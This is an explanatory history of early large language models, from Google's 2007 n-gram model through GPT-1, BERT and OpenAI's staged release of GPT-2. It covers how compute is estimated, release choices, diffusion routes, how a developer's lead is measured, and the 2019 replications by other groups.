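# The early development of large language models: who built them, how long a lead lasted, and how release decisions and competition spread the technology

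## Language models, what can be released and how a lead is measured

A large language model is a neural network with very many parameters, trained on a large body of text to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to write, translate, program and look things up. When the American company OpenAI described its model GPT-3 in May 2020, no other organisation had announced anything comparable. Six years later, several companies in the United States and China offer far stronger models, and anyone with the hardware can download and run some of them. The technology spread partly because developers published their work and partly because rivals reproduced it without help. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of what goes into a model.

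### Predicting the next word

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text. After "She put the kettle on and waited for it to", it might assign 70% to "boil", 10% to "whistle" and almost nothing to "Tuesday". A program picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. Repeating this a few hundred times produces an essay or a piece of code.

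During training, the program compares the model's prediction with the word that came next in the text. The penalty, which researchers call the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. If the model gave "boil" a probability of 70%, the loss is 0.36; at 1%, it would be 4.6. The program then adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the loss slightly, and repeats the process over billions of words.

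Those internal numbers are called parameters, and GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Their values at the end of training are called weights. The weights fit in a file (about 350 gigabytes for GPT-3), and anyone who has the file can run and alter the model. Text enters the model as tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. The web text used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

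Nearly all of these models are transformers, a network design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer has an attention step, in which every position takes in information from earlier positions, weighted by how much each one matters. For example, to continue a sentence about a kettle that breaks off at "waited for it to", the network has to connect "it" with "kettle". A second step then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the result into probabilities for the next token. A transformer processes all the positions of a training passage at once, while older designs went through the text one word at a time. This suits graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many small calculations in parallel.

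Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The first, pretraining, is long and expensive. It uses general text and produces a model that continues text well but may respond to a question with more questions. The second, fine-tuning, trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations for it to imitate or answers that human raters preferred. Fine-tuning costs far less, and developers use it to turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

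### How much computation a model takes

Kaplan's group, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers of many sizes and found that the loss falls smoothly as parameters, text and computation grow. Doubling the parameters, given enough text, lowers the loss by about 5%. Because this gain is so regular, a developer can forecast a larger model's loss before paying to train it.

The usual yardstick for such comparisons is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Kaplan and colleagues gave a simple rule for it: 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training program then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, at roughly twice the cost, which adds four more. GPT-3's training covered 300 billion tokens, so:

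6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15E+23 FLOP

Here E+23 means "times 10 to the power of 23". The rule leaves out the computation for comparing tokens with one another in the attention step, which grows with the length of the passage. For GPT-3, with passages of 2,048 tokens, this omission is about 1.4%. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, estimates that GPT-4 (2023) took 2.1E+25 FLOP to train, about 67 times as much as GPT-3.

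For sparse models, in which only part of the network works on any one token, the formula should use only the parameters active per token. The Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion per token, so putting the total in the formula would overstate the compute more than tenfold. GPT-3 is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters on every token. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies published by the think tank Rethink Priorities in 2022, Ben Cottier uses "GPT-3-like" only for dense text-predicting models trained with at least 1E+23 FLOP.

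The formula also covers only the final training run. Cottier estimates that computing cost $12 million for GPT-3's final run and $49 million for the whole project, including experiments and failed attempts. Both figures are rough, and his 90% interval for the whole project runs from $15 million to $130 million.

### What a developer can release or withhold

A developer can keep a new model entirely secret, or it can disclose that the model exists and how well it performs. It can publish a paper on the method, and it can release the hyperparameters (settings that people choose before training, such as the number of layers and the size of each adjustment), the training code, the data or the weights. It can also sell access through an API, an interface through which users send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers, or build a finished product. These are separate decisions,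 and the different kinds of release save an imitator very different amounts of work.

The knowledge that a large model is worth building is the easiest thing to pass on, and it may be the most valuable to a strong competitor. According to Cottier, Google and its sister company DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips for a model like GPT-3, but held back because they did not know how useful it would be or how predictably a larger one would improve. He guesses that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on scaling, nobody else would have found either result for another six months, with a 90% interval of one to eighteen months. Nobody can check this guess, but a company hesitating to spend tens of millions of dollars learns a lot from seeing that another company's spending produced a useful model.

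A paper can also list the full hyperparameters, the settings chosen for a model and its training. Cottier thinks this saves a replicator about 8% of the total compute cost (90% interval 1% to 20%) by reducing trial and error. EleutherAI, an independent research collective trying to build an open GPT-3, saved perhaps a month by copying OpenAI's published settings. The lack of training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months, but delayed Meta, which had more people and money, by only two weeks. EleutherAI lost about another four weeks because it lacked a large enough dataset and the code to prepare one.

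These are one researcher's best guesses about two projects, and one of the intervals extends to zero. They suggest that published code and data save weeks or months, and help small groups most. The main obstacles in Cottier's cases were obtaining computing power and experienced engineers, which a paper does not provide.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose complete weights and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) are available, along with the architecture and enough code to run it on any input. Someone who downloads all this has an equal model the same day, without training it. They still don't know how to build the next model, and they may struggle even to run this one. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least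 eight high-end GPUs, which cost about $200,000, not counting servers. Those who can run a downloaded model, on their own machines or rented ones, save a lot compared with paying for an API. Cottier estimated that generating 150 million words in 2022 cost $240 in computing with the downloadable model BLOOM and $4,000 through OpenAI's API.

An API gives an imitator much less: a standard to aim at and outputs to train on. It sometimes reveals technical details too, as when outsiders used EleutherAI's testing software to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind OpenAI's API. A finished product such as ChatGPT reveals even less about the model, since filters and other hidden software may stand between the model and the user, but it does show rivals that customers exist.

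Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged these choices in six levels, and later writers on openness still use her categories.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Larger versions over a period of months | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through a website or chat window | ChatGPT |
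| Cloud or API | Queries from their own programs, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, without every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Solaiman placed each system by its first release, so GPT-2 stays under "staged" although anyone can now download it. The levels do not quite form a single scale, because staged release is a timetable for moving through the others. A developer can also restrict who has access at most of the levels. Meta, for example, gave the weights of OPT-175B to researchers who applied for them. Solaiman treats this restriction as a separate choice and warns that it is unreliable for downloads, because a recipient can send the files to someone else.

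Developers that release downloadable models can still disclose little about them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave thirteen companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open-weight models, averaged 30, below the overall mean of about 40. The overall mean had been 58 a year earlier. New questions and newly included companies account for some of the fall, but companies also stopped disclosing some information. The Israeli company AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Training data and training compute are among the things companies disclose least, so outsiders have to guess the numbers that go into the formula above. Epoch AI puts GPT-5's training compute at 6.6E+25 FLOP and labels the figure "speculative".

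### How models and know-how spread

Diffusion is the spread of models, code, data and know-how from one developer to others. The simplest route is open publication, in which the developer puts the weights or code where others can take them. In a leak, someone does this without permission. In 2022, Stability AI launched its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked within 12 days.

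Other routes require the newcomer to train a model. Replication means training one from scratch to match an existing model in design and performance; Cottier requires the same architecture, and benchmark scores within two percentage points of the original's. In incremental research, a developer makes some changes to a known method and gets a comparable or better result, without trying to copy any one model. Most organisations that had a GPT-3-like model before May 2022 got it this way. In independent discovery, two groups reach the same result without either learning it from the other, usually because both had read the same earlier work. From outside, this looks much like incremental research, and telling them apart requires knowing what the second team had seen and when it started.

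In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many prompts, collects the answers and trains a second model, usually a smaller one, to produce similar answers. Access through an API is enough for this, so keeping a model's weights secret only partly protects it. Developers also distil their own models. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 needs a server full of GPUs, but a distilled version with 8 billion parameters runs on a personal computer.

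Engineers who change employers also take with them knowledge that rarely gets into papers, such as how to spot and rescue a failing training run. Cottier estimates that a team building a GPT-3-like model needs at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion parameters or more. A couple of well-chosen hires could bring that experience.

Cottier left leaks and espionage out of his case studies because they did not seem to have mattered up to 2022. That impression is weak evidence, since a successful theft leaves few public traces. The routes also reinforce one another. Published tools, datasets and smaller models make it easier to replicate a large model that its developer never released, a process he calls a "diffusion cascade".

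### Two measures of a lead

Two measures of a developer's lead are common. The time to a rival model runs until another organisation has built an equal or better model, whether or not the public can use it. The time to a downloadable model runs until outsiders can download the weights of an equal or better one.

Suppose a company called Alder finishes training a model in January of year 1 and announces it in July. Its rival Birch finishes an equally capable model in March of year 2 but tells nobody until December. In September of year 3, a third company, Cedar, publishes the weights of a model that is just as capable.

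| Counting from | Birch finishes training | Birch announces | Cedar publishes weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder finishes training | 14 months | 23 months | 32 months |
| Alder announces | 8 months | 17 months | 26 months |

Alder's lead, counted from its announcement, lasted 8 months by the first measure and 26 months by the second. Both figures are correct. A company with money and engineers caught up within a year, while a university laboratory that needed the weights waited more than two. The length of the lead also depends on the starting point, because Alder had the model for six months before announcing it. Outside observers will believe that Alder is still the only company with such a model until Birch announces its own in December of year 2.

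The fairest measure of the lead between the two companies is 14 months, counted from the end of one's training to the end of the other's. The 8-month figure is better for judging how fast a rival can react to news. Published estimates often mix different kinds of dates because the date training ended is so often unknown.

The length of GPT-3's lead depends on which dates are used. Rethink Priorities counts 7 months from GPT-3 to a better model, DeepMind's Gopher, and 23 months to OPT-175B. The first figure runs from GPT-3's publication to December 2020, when DeepMind had its model. DeepMind published a year later, so counting to its announcement would give a lead of about 18 months. Cottier also thinks OpenAI could have published its paper four months earlier, which would lengthen the 7 months to about 11.

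The definition of "equal" can change the measured lead just as much. OPT-175B scored about 2% below GPT-3 on average over 14 benchmarks and only just met the threshold. A stricter test would require a clearly better model that anyone can download without requesting access. Cottier was 90% confident that no such model existed in mid-November 2022, more than 29 months after GPT-3.

Recent trackers measure the lag backwards from the open-weight model's release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses the formula gap = D − T, where D is the release date of the open-weight model and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached the same score. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, matched a score that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. This method can't measure the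 lag behind a closed model that no open-weight model has yet matched, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which stood nine points above GLM-5.2 on the same index. It also relies on release dates, so if a company holds back a finished closed model for half a year, the measured lag is half a year too short.

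## The first large language models, 2007 to 2018

Which large language model came first depends on what counts as one. The earliest system called by that name was a translation model that Google described in 2007, and it contained no neural network. ULMFiT and ELMo, two candidates from early 2018, were neural networks that learned from general text and then helped with many tasks. OpenAI's GPT-1, from June 2018, shared these traits and was also a transformer trained to predict the next token, which makes it the closest ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT. Google's BERT followed in October and scored higher than GPT-1, but it learned to fill gaps in a text instead of continuing it.

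### Counting phrases at Google

Translation programs in the 2000s produced many candidate sentences and used a language model to score how much each one read like natural English. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) described a model built from n-grams, which are runs of n words. Such a model is a table of how often each run occurs in a body of text. If "waited for it to" occurs 1,000 times and "boil" comes next in 30 of them, the model gives "boil" a probability of 3%.

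Most long phrases never occur even in an enormous body of text, and a count of zero doesn't make a phrase impossible. Kneser-Ney smoothing, the standard remedy at the time, moves some probability from common phrases to unseen ones, but it takes a lot of computation on very large tables. Brants's group proposed a cruder method and named it Stupid Backoff. When a phrase is missing from the table, the program drops its first word, looks up the shorter phrase and multiplies that phrase's score by a fixed penalty. With a penalty of 0.4, if the shorter phrase scores 5%, the full phrase gets a score of 2%. These scores don't add up to 100%, so they aren't true probabilities. But the method took little computation, and with enough text it came close to Kneser-Ney in quality.

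Google split the training across many machines, used up to 2 trillion tokens of text and produced a table of up to 300 billion n-grams. It used nearly seven times as much text as OpenAI used for GPT-3, and the table had more entries than GPT-3 has parameters. But a table of counts can't generalise. Counting many sentences about kettles boiling doesn't help it predict that saucepans boil, and its predictions are based on only the last few words.

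Translation researchers kept using the term in this older sense. *Very Large Language Models*, a bibliography page on machine translation, lists 15 publications about handling such tables. These tables showed how much a developer with enough machines could gain from unlabelled text, though they are not large language models in the present sense.

### Reusing a trained network

Ten years later, neural networks had replaced tables of counts in the best systems, but developers still trained most of them from scratch for each task. Someone building a spam filter collected thousands of emails, marked each one by hand and trained a network that learned English only from those emails. Ready-made word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers, helped a little, but they gave "bank" the same numbers in "river bank" and "bank loan".

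In February 2018, Peters, Neumann and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington removed this last limitation in *Deep contextualized word representations*. They trained a language model on about 30 million sentences from a public benchmark. The model was an LSTM, an older design that reads one word at a time and carries a running memory forward. One half predicted the next word, and the other half read backwards and predicted the previous one. The group then froze the network, ran it over each new sentence and passed its internal numbers for every word, which they called ELMo, to a separate program built for the task. Adding ELMo to existing systems set new records on six tasks. On SQuAD, a test of questions about Wikipedia passages, the score rose from 81.1 to 85.8.

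Each task still needed its own program built on top of the language model. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, had avoided this a month earlier by fine-tuning the whole model. Jeremy Howard worked at fast.ai, a small research and teaching group, and Sebastian Ruder at the Insight Centre in Ireland. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le had tried the same idea in 2015, but their version needed millions of documents from the task's own field. Howard and Ruder thought the training technique was at fault, because a network trained hard on a small set of examples soon forgets what it learned before.

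Their method, ULMFiT, has three stages. The LSTM first learns to predict words in 28,595 Wikipedia articles, which total 103 million words. It then continues predicting words on text from the task, such as film reviews. Finally, it learns to classify that text, training only the last layer at first and then including the earlier ones one at a time. Earlier layers also change more slowly, which preserves the general knowledge in them. Given 100 labelled film reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones, ULMFiT did as well as a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many labelled reviews.

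Both teams released their code and trained weights, so others could skip the most expensive stage. *Low Resource Text Classification with ULMFit and Backtranslation* (2019), for example, started from ULMFiT's downloadable Wikipedia model. However, a rerun of the original ULMFiT code gave somewhat worse scores than Howard and Ruder had published.

Howard has since argued that ULMFiT was one of the first large language models. In a 2025 online comment, posted as jph00, he wrote that of the three systems that inspired GPT-1, only ULMFiT fine-tuned the full language model. He is judging his own work, but OpenAI described GPT-1 at the time as an extension of ULMFiT.

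### From Google to OpenAI and back

GPT-1 also built on the transformer, which Google had published in June 2017. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues designed it for translation and described it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). It was fast to train because it processed all the words at once. The group's larger model trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs and scored 41.8 for English to French on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier system, which combined several models, had scored 41.3 and taken about fifty times as much computation to train.

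This transformer had two halves. The encoder read the sentence to be translated, and every position in it could draw on every other. The decoder wrote the translation, so each of its positions could draw only on the words already written. OpenAI and Google each later built a language model from one of the halves.

OpenAI took the decoder. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, trained it to predict the next token in BooksCorpus, an existing collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books. They chose books because a novel has long connected passages, whereas the benchmark behind ELMo had its sentences in shuffled order. The usual figure for GPT-1's size, 117 million parameters, does not appear in the paper, but the published settings lead to nearly the same number. The network has 12 layers and represents each token by 768 numbers,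 and a layer of this kind holds about 12 × 768² parameters:

12 × 12 × 768² ≈ 85 million in the layers

40,000 × 768 ≈ 31 million in the token vectors

GPT-1 has about 116 million parameters. Training it took a month on eight GPUs. When OpenAI announced the model on 11 June 2018, it put the total compute at 0.96 petaflop-days, or about 8.3E+19 FLOP. GPT-3's training run, two years later, used about 3,800 times as much. OpenAI called the month of training expensive and said it was releasing the model partly so that nobody else would have to repeat it.

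For each task, Radford's group rewrote the input as one stretch of text, added a small output layer and fine-tuned the whole network. GPT-1 beat the previous best result on 9 of 12 tasks. It could also do a few tasks without fine-tuning. To classify a film review, the researchers added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" a higher probability of coming next. This method identified the reviewer's opinion correctly about 80% of the time. OpenAI noticed that the model's scores on other tasks rose as it got better at predicting text, and concluded that more data and computation would probably bring further gains.

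Google followed four months later with *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which used the transformer's encoder and deliberately copied GPT-1 in most other respects. The smaller of its two models matched GPT-1's size, at 110 million parameters, and had the same number of layers and the same activation function. The larger model had 340 million parameters. BERT learned from BooksCorpus and English Wikipedia, which together held 3.3 billion words, about four times GPT-1's text. The smaller model trained on 16 of Google's own TPU chips and the larger one on 64, for four days each. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the larger BERT scored 80.5 and GPT-1 scored 72.8.

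BERT's better results might have come entirely from its much larger training text. To test this, Devlin's group trained another model of BERT's smaller size on the same text with the same settings, but had it read only from left to right, as GPT-1 does. On SQuAD, which tests finding an answer in a passage, this model scored 77.8, against 87.9 for a version that used the words on both sides. Using both sides helped only a little on some other tasks, such as MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, where the gap was under two points.

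BERT built on earlier research. Google took a baseline and a tested set of settings from OpenAI's GPT-1 paper, just as OpenAI had taken its network design from Google's transformer paper. Researchers also carried know-how between institutions. Kenton Lee, for example, co-wrote the ELMo paper at the University of Washington and the BERT paper at Google. Google announced BERT four months after OpenAI announced GPT-1, but it may have begun some of the work before GPT-1 appeared.

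### Why BERT was poor at writing

During training, Devlin's group picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them and had BERT predict the originals from the words on both sides. In "She put the ___ on and waited for it to boil", the word "boil" makes "kettle" an easy guess, but a model reading from left to right would not have reached "boil" yet. Google had to hide words because a network that could see both sides while predicting every word would also have seen the answers.

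This training suits reading better than writing, because BERT rarely had to predict a word with no text after it. A program can use BERT to write by repeatedly adding a gap at the end of a text and filling it, but the results are poor. Filling several gaps at once is no better, because BERT predicts each hidden word separately. Given "She flew to ___ ___", it might predict "San" for the first gap and "York" for the second, since San Francisco and New York are both plausible. GPT-1 would predict "San" first and take it into account when predicting the next word.

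BERT is also slow at generating text. Every position draws on every other, so adding a word changes the calculation for all the earlier words, and the program has to redo it. A left-to-right model can keep its earlier results. Devlin's group mentioned in a footnote that the left-to-right form of the transformer was the one that could be used to generate text. In 2018 BERT's weakness at this seemed minor, because the main benchmarks tested whether a model could classify sentences or pick out answers, which doesn't require generating text.

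The table lists the candidates. For ULMFiT and ELMo, the sizes are calculated from the published dimensions and cover only the LSTM layers.

| Model | Date | Builder | Size | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's n-gram model | June 2007 | Google | Up to 300 billion n-grams | Up to 2 trillion tokens |
| ULMFiT | January 2018 | fast.ai and Insight Centre | 20 to 30 million parameters | 103 million words |
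| ELMo | February 2018 | Allen Institute for AI and University of Washington | About 75 million parameters | About 30 million sentences |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | OpenAI | 117 million parameters | About 800 million words |
| BERT | October 2018 | Google | 110 and 340 million parameters | 3.3 billion words |

If a large language model is a big neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, GPT-1 is the safest choice for the first, because its successors kept its design and mainly made it larger. Its size is a weaker argument, since ELMo was not much smaller and there is no agreed number of parameters that makes a model large. ULMFiT also has a fair claim, as it predicted the next word and reused the whole network.

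### Why everyone published

The developers of all four neural models released their code and weights, and had trained the models on text that other researchers could also get. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation at Oxford's law faculty, Shevlane explains why a company would share a model that had taken a month of computing to train. He studies the rules, many of them unwritten, about who may see, use and pass on research results. He interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021 and also drew on blog posts and Twitter.

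The most important of these rules concern conferences. AI researchers submit short papers, typically about eight pages, to a few prestigious conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, where other researchers review them. Many authors also put the paper online straight away. Once it is out, anyone may use the ideas, and the authors can ask only for a citation. The credit they receive helps them get jobs. Advertisements for research posts often ask for first-author papers at named conferences, and some corporate laboratories consider publications for promotions. A company that forbade its researchers to publish would have hurt their careers and probably found it harder to hire.

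Researchers also expected to see the software. Shevlane compares the code behind an AI experiment to a biologist's lab notebook, because others need it to repeat the work. The trained model is evidence too, since anyone who downloads it can check the scores in the paper. Unlike a notebook, a language model can also do practical work, such as sorting a company's email, so conference rules meant for sharing findings also spread working tools.

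Shevlane held his interviews after OpenAI started an argument about these customs by withholding GPT-2 in 2019, so some interviewees may have described the customs as more settled than they were. Still, the releases of 2018 fit his account well. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-1 announcement that the practical uses of learning from unlabelled text were still often limited, so companies then had little business to protect by keeping their work secret. A company that wanted protection could publish and also apply for a patent. Brants, Dean and colleagues (2008) applied for a US patent on Google's n-gram system under the same title as their paper.

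No one is known to have held a lead in this period by withholding a language model, though a secret model could have existed. Google's advantage in 2007 came from its computers, and it had published its method. OpenAI had the best model of its kind for about four months in 2018, but its competitors could download the model during that time. Rivalry between the two companies made the technology spread faster because each announced its progress by publishing it.

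### The first doubts about openness

In February 2018, four months before GPT-1, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) warned that criminals and governments could use AI for hacking, surveillance and propaganda. It mentioned machine-written text as a possible way to impersonate people or sway public opinion. The report's 26 authors came from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere, and their work had begun with a workshop at Oxford a year before publication.

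The group accepted that openness was the norm in machine learning and had real benefits, but asked whether researchers should delay some results, or never publish them, for security reasons. Computer security had a precedent, since people who find a flaw in important software often give its makers time to fix it before telling the public. AI researchers who held results back usually did so to protect intellectual property or to keep a competitor from beating them to a result.

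One proposal was "central access", an arrangement much like an API. Companies already sold image recognition this way, and Brundage's group wondered whether it could also limit misuse, but they expected that cheaper computing and more widespread expertise would eventually let others build the same tools. Other proposals were to assess risks before publication and to share sensitive work only with trusted organisations. The report recommended studying all of these ideas but adopted none of them.

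It also warned that a company worried about competitors could present its secrecy as a safety measure, so Brundage and colleagues wanted anyone who restricted publication to give their reasons in public. Three of the authors, Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI.

OpenAI expressed a similar view in its Charter, the statement of principles it adopted in 2018. It said that it published most of its AI research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. It did not say how dangerous a result would have to be before it was held back, or who would decide. OpenAI released GPT-1 in full that same year, and first held back a language model on these grounds in February 2019, with GPT-2.

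## GPT-2 and the first withheld model, 2019

GPT-2 kept the basic design of GPT-1, but its largest version had about 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It chose pages that had been linked on the discussion site Reddit, where other users had given the link a score of at least 3. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 with a paper and a much smaller version that anyone could download. It withheld the larger versions, the training code and the training text.

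The quality of GPT-2's writing surprised people. Given two sentences about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, the model wrote several more paragraphs about an invented Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) acknowledged that a good sample usually took a few tries. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half the samples were reasonable. The model also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water.

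GPT-2's improvement over earlier models varied by test. Researchers score language models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among ten equally likely ones. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 8.6, compared with the previous record of 99. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it scored 17.5, compared with 18.3. Shevlane quotes a researcher who joked on Twitter that an improvement of 0.8 had apparently made the model dangerous.

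### Why OpenAI held it back

OpenAI said it withheld the model because people could use such a system to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abuse and automate spam. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, described in an interview how this worry grew inside the company during 2018. Staff who tried early versions compared them to deepfakes, and some asked that nothing be released before the American midterm elections in November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron generated fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and alarmed colleagues further by sending them the results without picking out the best ones.

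OpenAI also wanted to set a precedent. Cameron said the decision was partly symbolic, because if researchers did not start changing their publication habits while the idea still seemed like a joke, they would not be ready when it mattered, perhaps five years later. OpenAI was more tentative in its announcement, calling the decision an experiment and saying it was not sure the decision was right.

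The third influence was Google. On 29 January 2019, Google researchers published a blog post about Transformer-XL, a network design related to GPT-2's, and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting uses. Cameron and others at OpenAI concluded that Google would soon have a similar model and would not draw attention to the risks. Holding a model back achieves nothing once someone else has released an equal one, so OpenAI had to act before Google if it wanted to try withholding one. It also wanted to shape how people talked about machine-written text before Google did.

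These accounts come from interviews given after the event by people with an interest in how it looked. But they include an admission that OpenAI was making a gesture as well as guarding against a danger, which a purely self-serving account would probably have left out.

### Four sizes in nine months

In February OpenAI promised to discuss its strategy again in six months, but did not commit to ever releasing the larger models. In May it adopted a plan it called "staged release", in which it would publish one size, watch what people did with it, and then decide about the next.

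| Size first announced | Corrected size | Release of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 124 million | 14 February 2019 |
| 345 million | 355 million | May 2019 |
| 762 million | 774 million | 20 August 2019 |
| 1.5 billion | 1,558 million | 5 November 2019 |

OpenAI had miscounted, so older articles give the smaller numbers for the same models. The calculation used above for GPT-1 confirms the corrected total of 124 million parameters for the smallest GPT-2. Its layers have 85 million, the same as GPT-1's, and its larger vocabulary of 50,257 tokens adds about 39 million.

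OpenAI gave four universities earlier access to the larger models for research on misuse, detection and bias. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) described long negotiations over the contracts for this access. Everyone else, including nearly all language model researchers, had to wait for the public releases.

### The attempts to match it

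The first came from researchers at the University of Washington who had asked for access to study machine-written disinformation. OpenAI offered them neither the largest model nor any weights, and would not let them change how the program picked each word. They built their own model, Grover, between April and late May. It used GPT-2's design, and its largest version had the same number of parameters, 1.5 billion (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019, *Defending Against Neural Fake News*). Training took two weeks on 256 cores of Google's TPU chips. Shevlane puts the cost of renting enough computing to reproduce GPT-2 at $25,000 to $50,000.

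Zellers and colleagues trained Grover on 120 gigabytes of news articles, each labelled with its headline, author, date and website. A user could supply a headline such as "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism" and get a matching article, which was much harder with GPT-2. The researchers had people rate the trustworthiness of 100 propaganda articles written by humans and 100 rewritten by Grover. The human articles scored 2.19 out of 3, and Grover's versions scored 2.42.

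The team published its training code, the smaller models and programs for detecting Grover's output. It sent the largest model only to researchers who asked by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that he checked applicants by searching for their names on Google. He thought the model was safe enough to publish, but held it back because some colleagues disagreed and he did not want to annoy them.

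In early June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would release it on 1 July unless someone changed his mind. He had never trained a transformer before. He estimated in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that the project had taken 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google had donated the rest of the computing, which he valued at about $43,000. He believed at the time that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. He also told Shevlane that OpenAI had made copying GPT-2 more attractive by making the model seem mysterious and forbidden.

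Leahy's model was poor. He had made mistakes in testing it, including letting training text into the test, and OpenAI helped him measure it properly. His *Addendum* (2019) gives perplexities of 109 on LAMBADA, where GPT-2 scored 8.6, and 44 on a smaller Wikipedia test, where GPT-2 scored 19. He doubted that it wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2. He said OpenAI's published code had given him about 80% of what he needed, but he had to guess the training settings. Zellers thought Leahy had used too little text and had probably got some of those settings wrong.

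Leahy did not release it. Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team, spoke to him about Russian disinformation and other possible misuses, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. He changed his mind after a call with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligent AI. Shlegeris told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that it was more important for laboratories with far more dangerous systems to be able to take their time one day without colleagues mocking or undercutting them. Leahy did not want to become famous for making that harder. He later co-founded EleutherAI.

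When OpenAI published the 774-million-parameter model on 20 August, it noted that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues released the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy in *OpenGPT-2*, along with a reconstruction of OpenAI's training text. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling. They had wanted to study GPT-2 but had not been given access, and they also wanted to show that OpenAI's precaution was too easy to get round. On most tests, their model did slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 and better than the next size down.

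The Brown students took most of their settings from Grover, whereas Leahy had guessed at his. They also used Grover's training code, with only modest changes. This is a small-scale example of Cottier's diffusion cascade. OpenAI withheld its training code, another group wrote and published its own, and a third used that code to reproduce OpenAI's model.

The students used about $500,000 of donated computing, though Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of it was wasted. They trained ten models with small variations, and the first was the best. They estimated that a single run cost about $50,000, and Gokaslan thought that someone willing to wait more than a month could do one for under $10,000. Training one such model therefore required about a tenth of the $500,000, or less.

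Salesforce, an American business software company, published CTRL in September. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained the 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 gigabytes of text, using 256 TPU cores for about two weeks, the same chip time as Grover. Each training passage began with a label for its source or topic, and users could choose from the same labels when generating text. Given the words "A knife", the model wrote a scene of terror under the label "Horror" and a four-star product review under "Reviews". Some critics of OpenAI had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be of much use to a propagandist. That objection did not apply to CTRL, and Salesforce let anyone download the weights.

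Salesforce argued that openness made its results reproducible and helped people defend against misuse, and that scientists could not be expected to police themselves. It also consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with many member organisations. Shevlane found that a few of the non-profit's staff had supplied a list of questions, which Salesforce answered in private. The staff did not recommend publication, so the consultation did not amount to outside approval.

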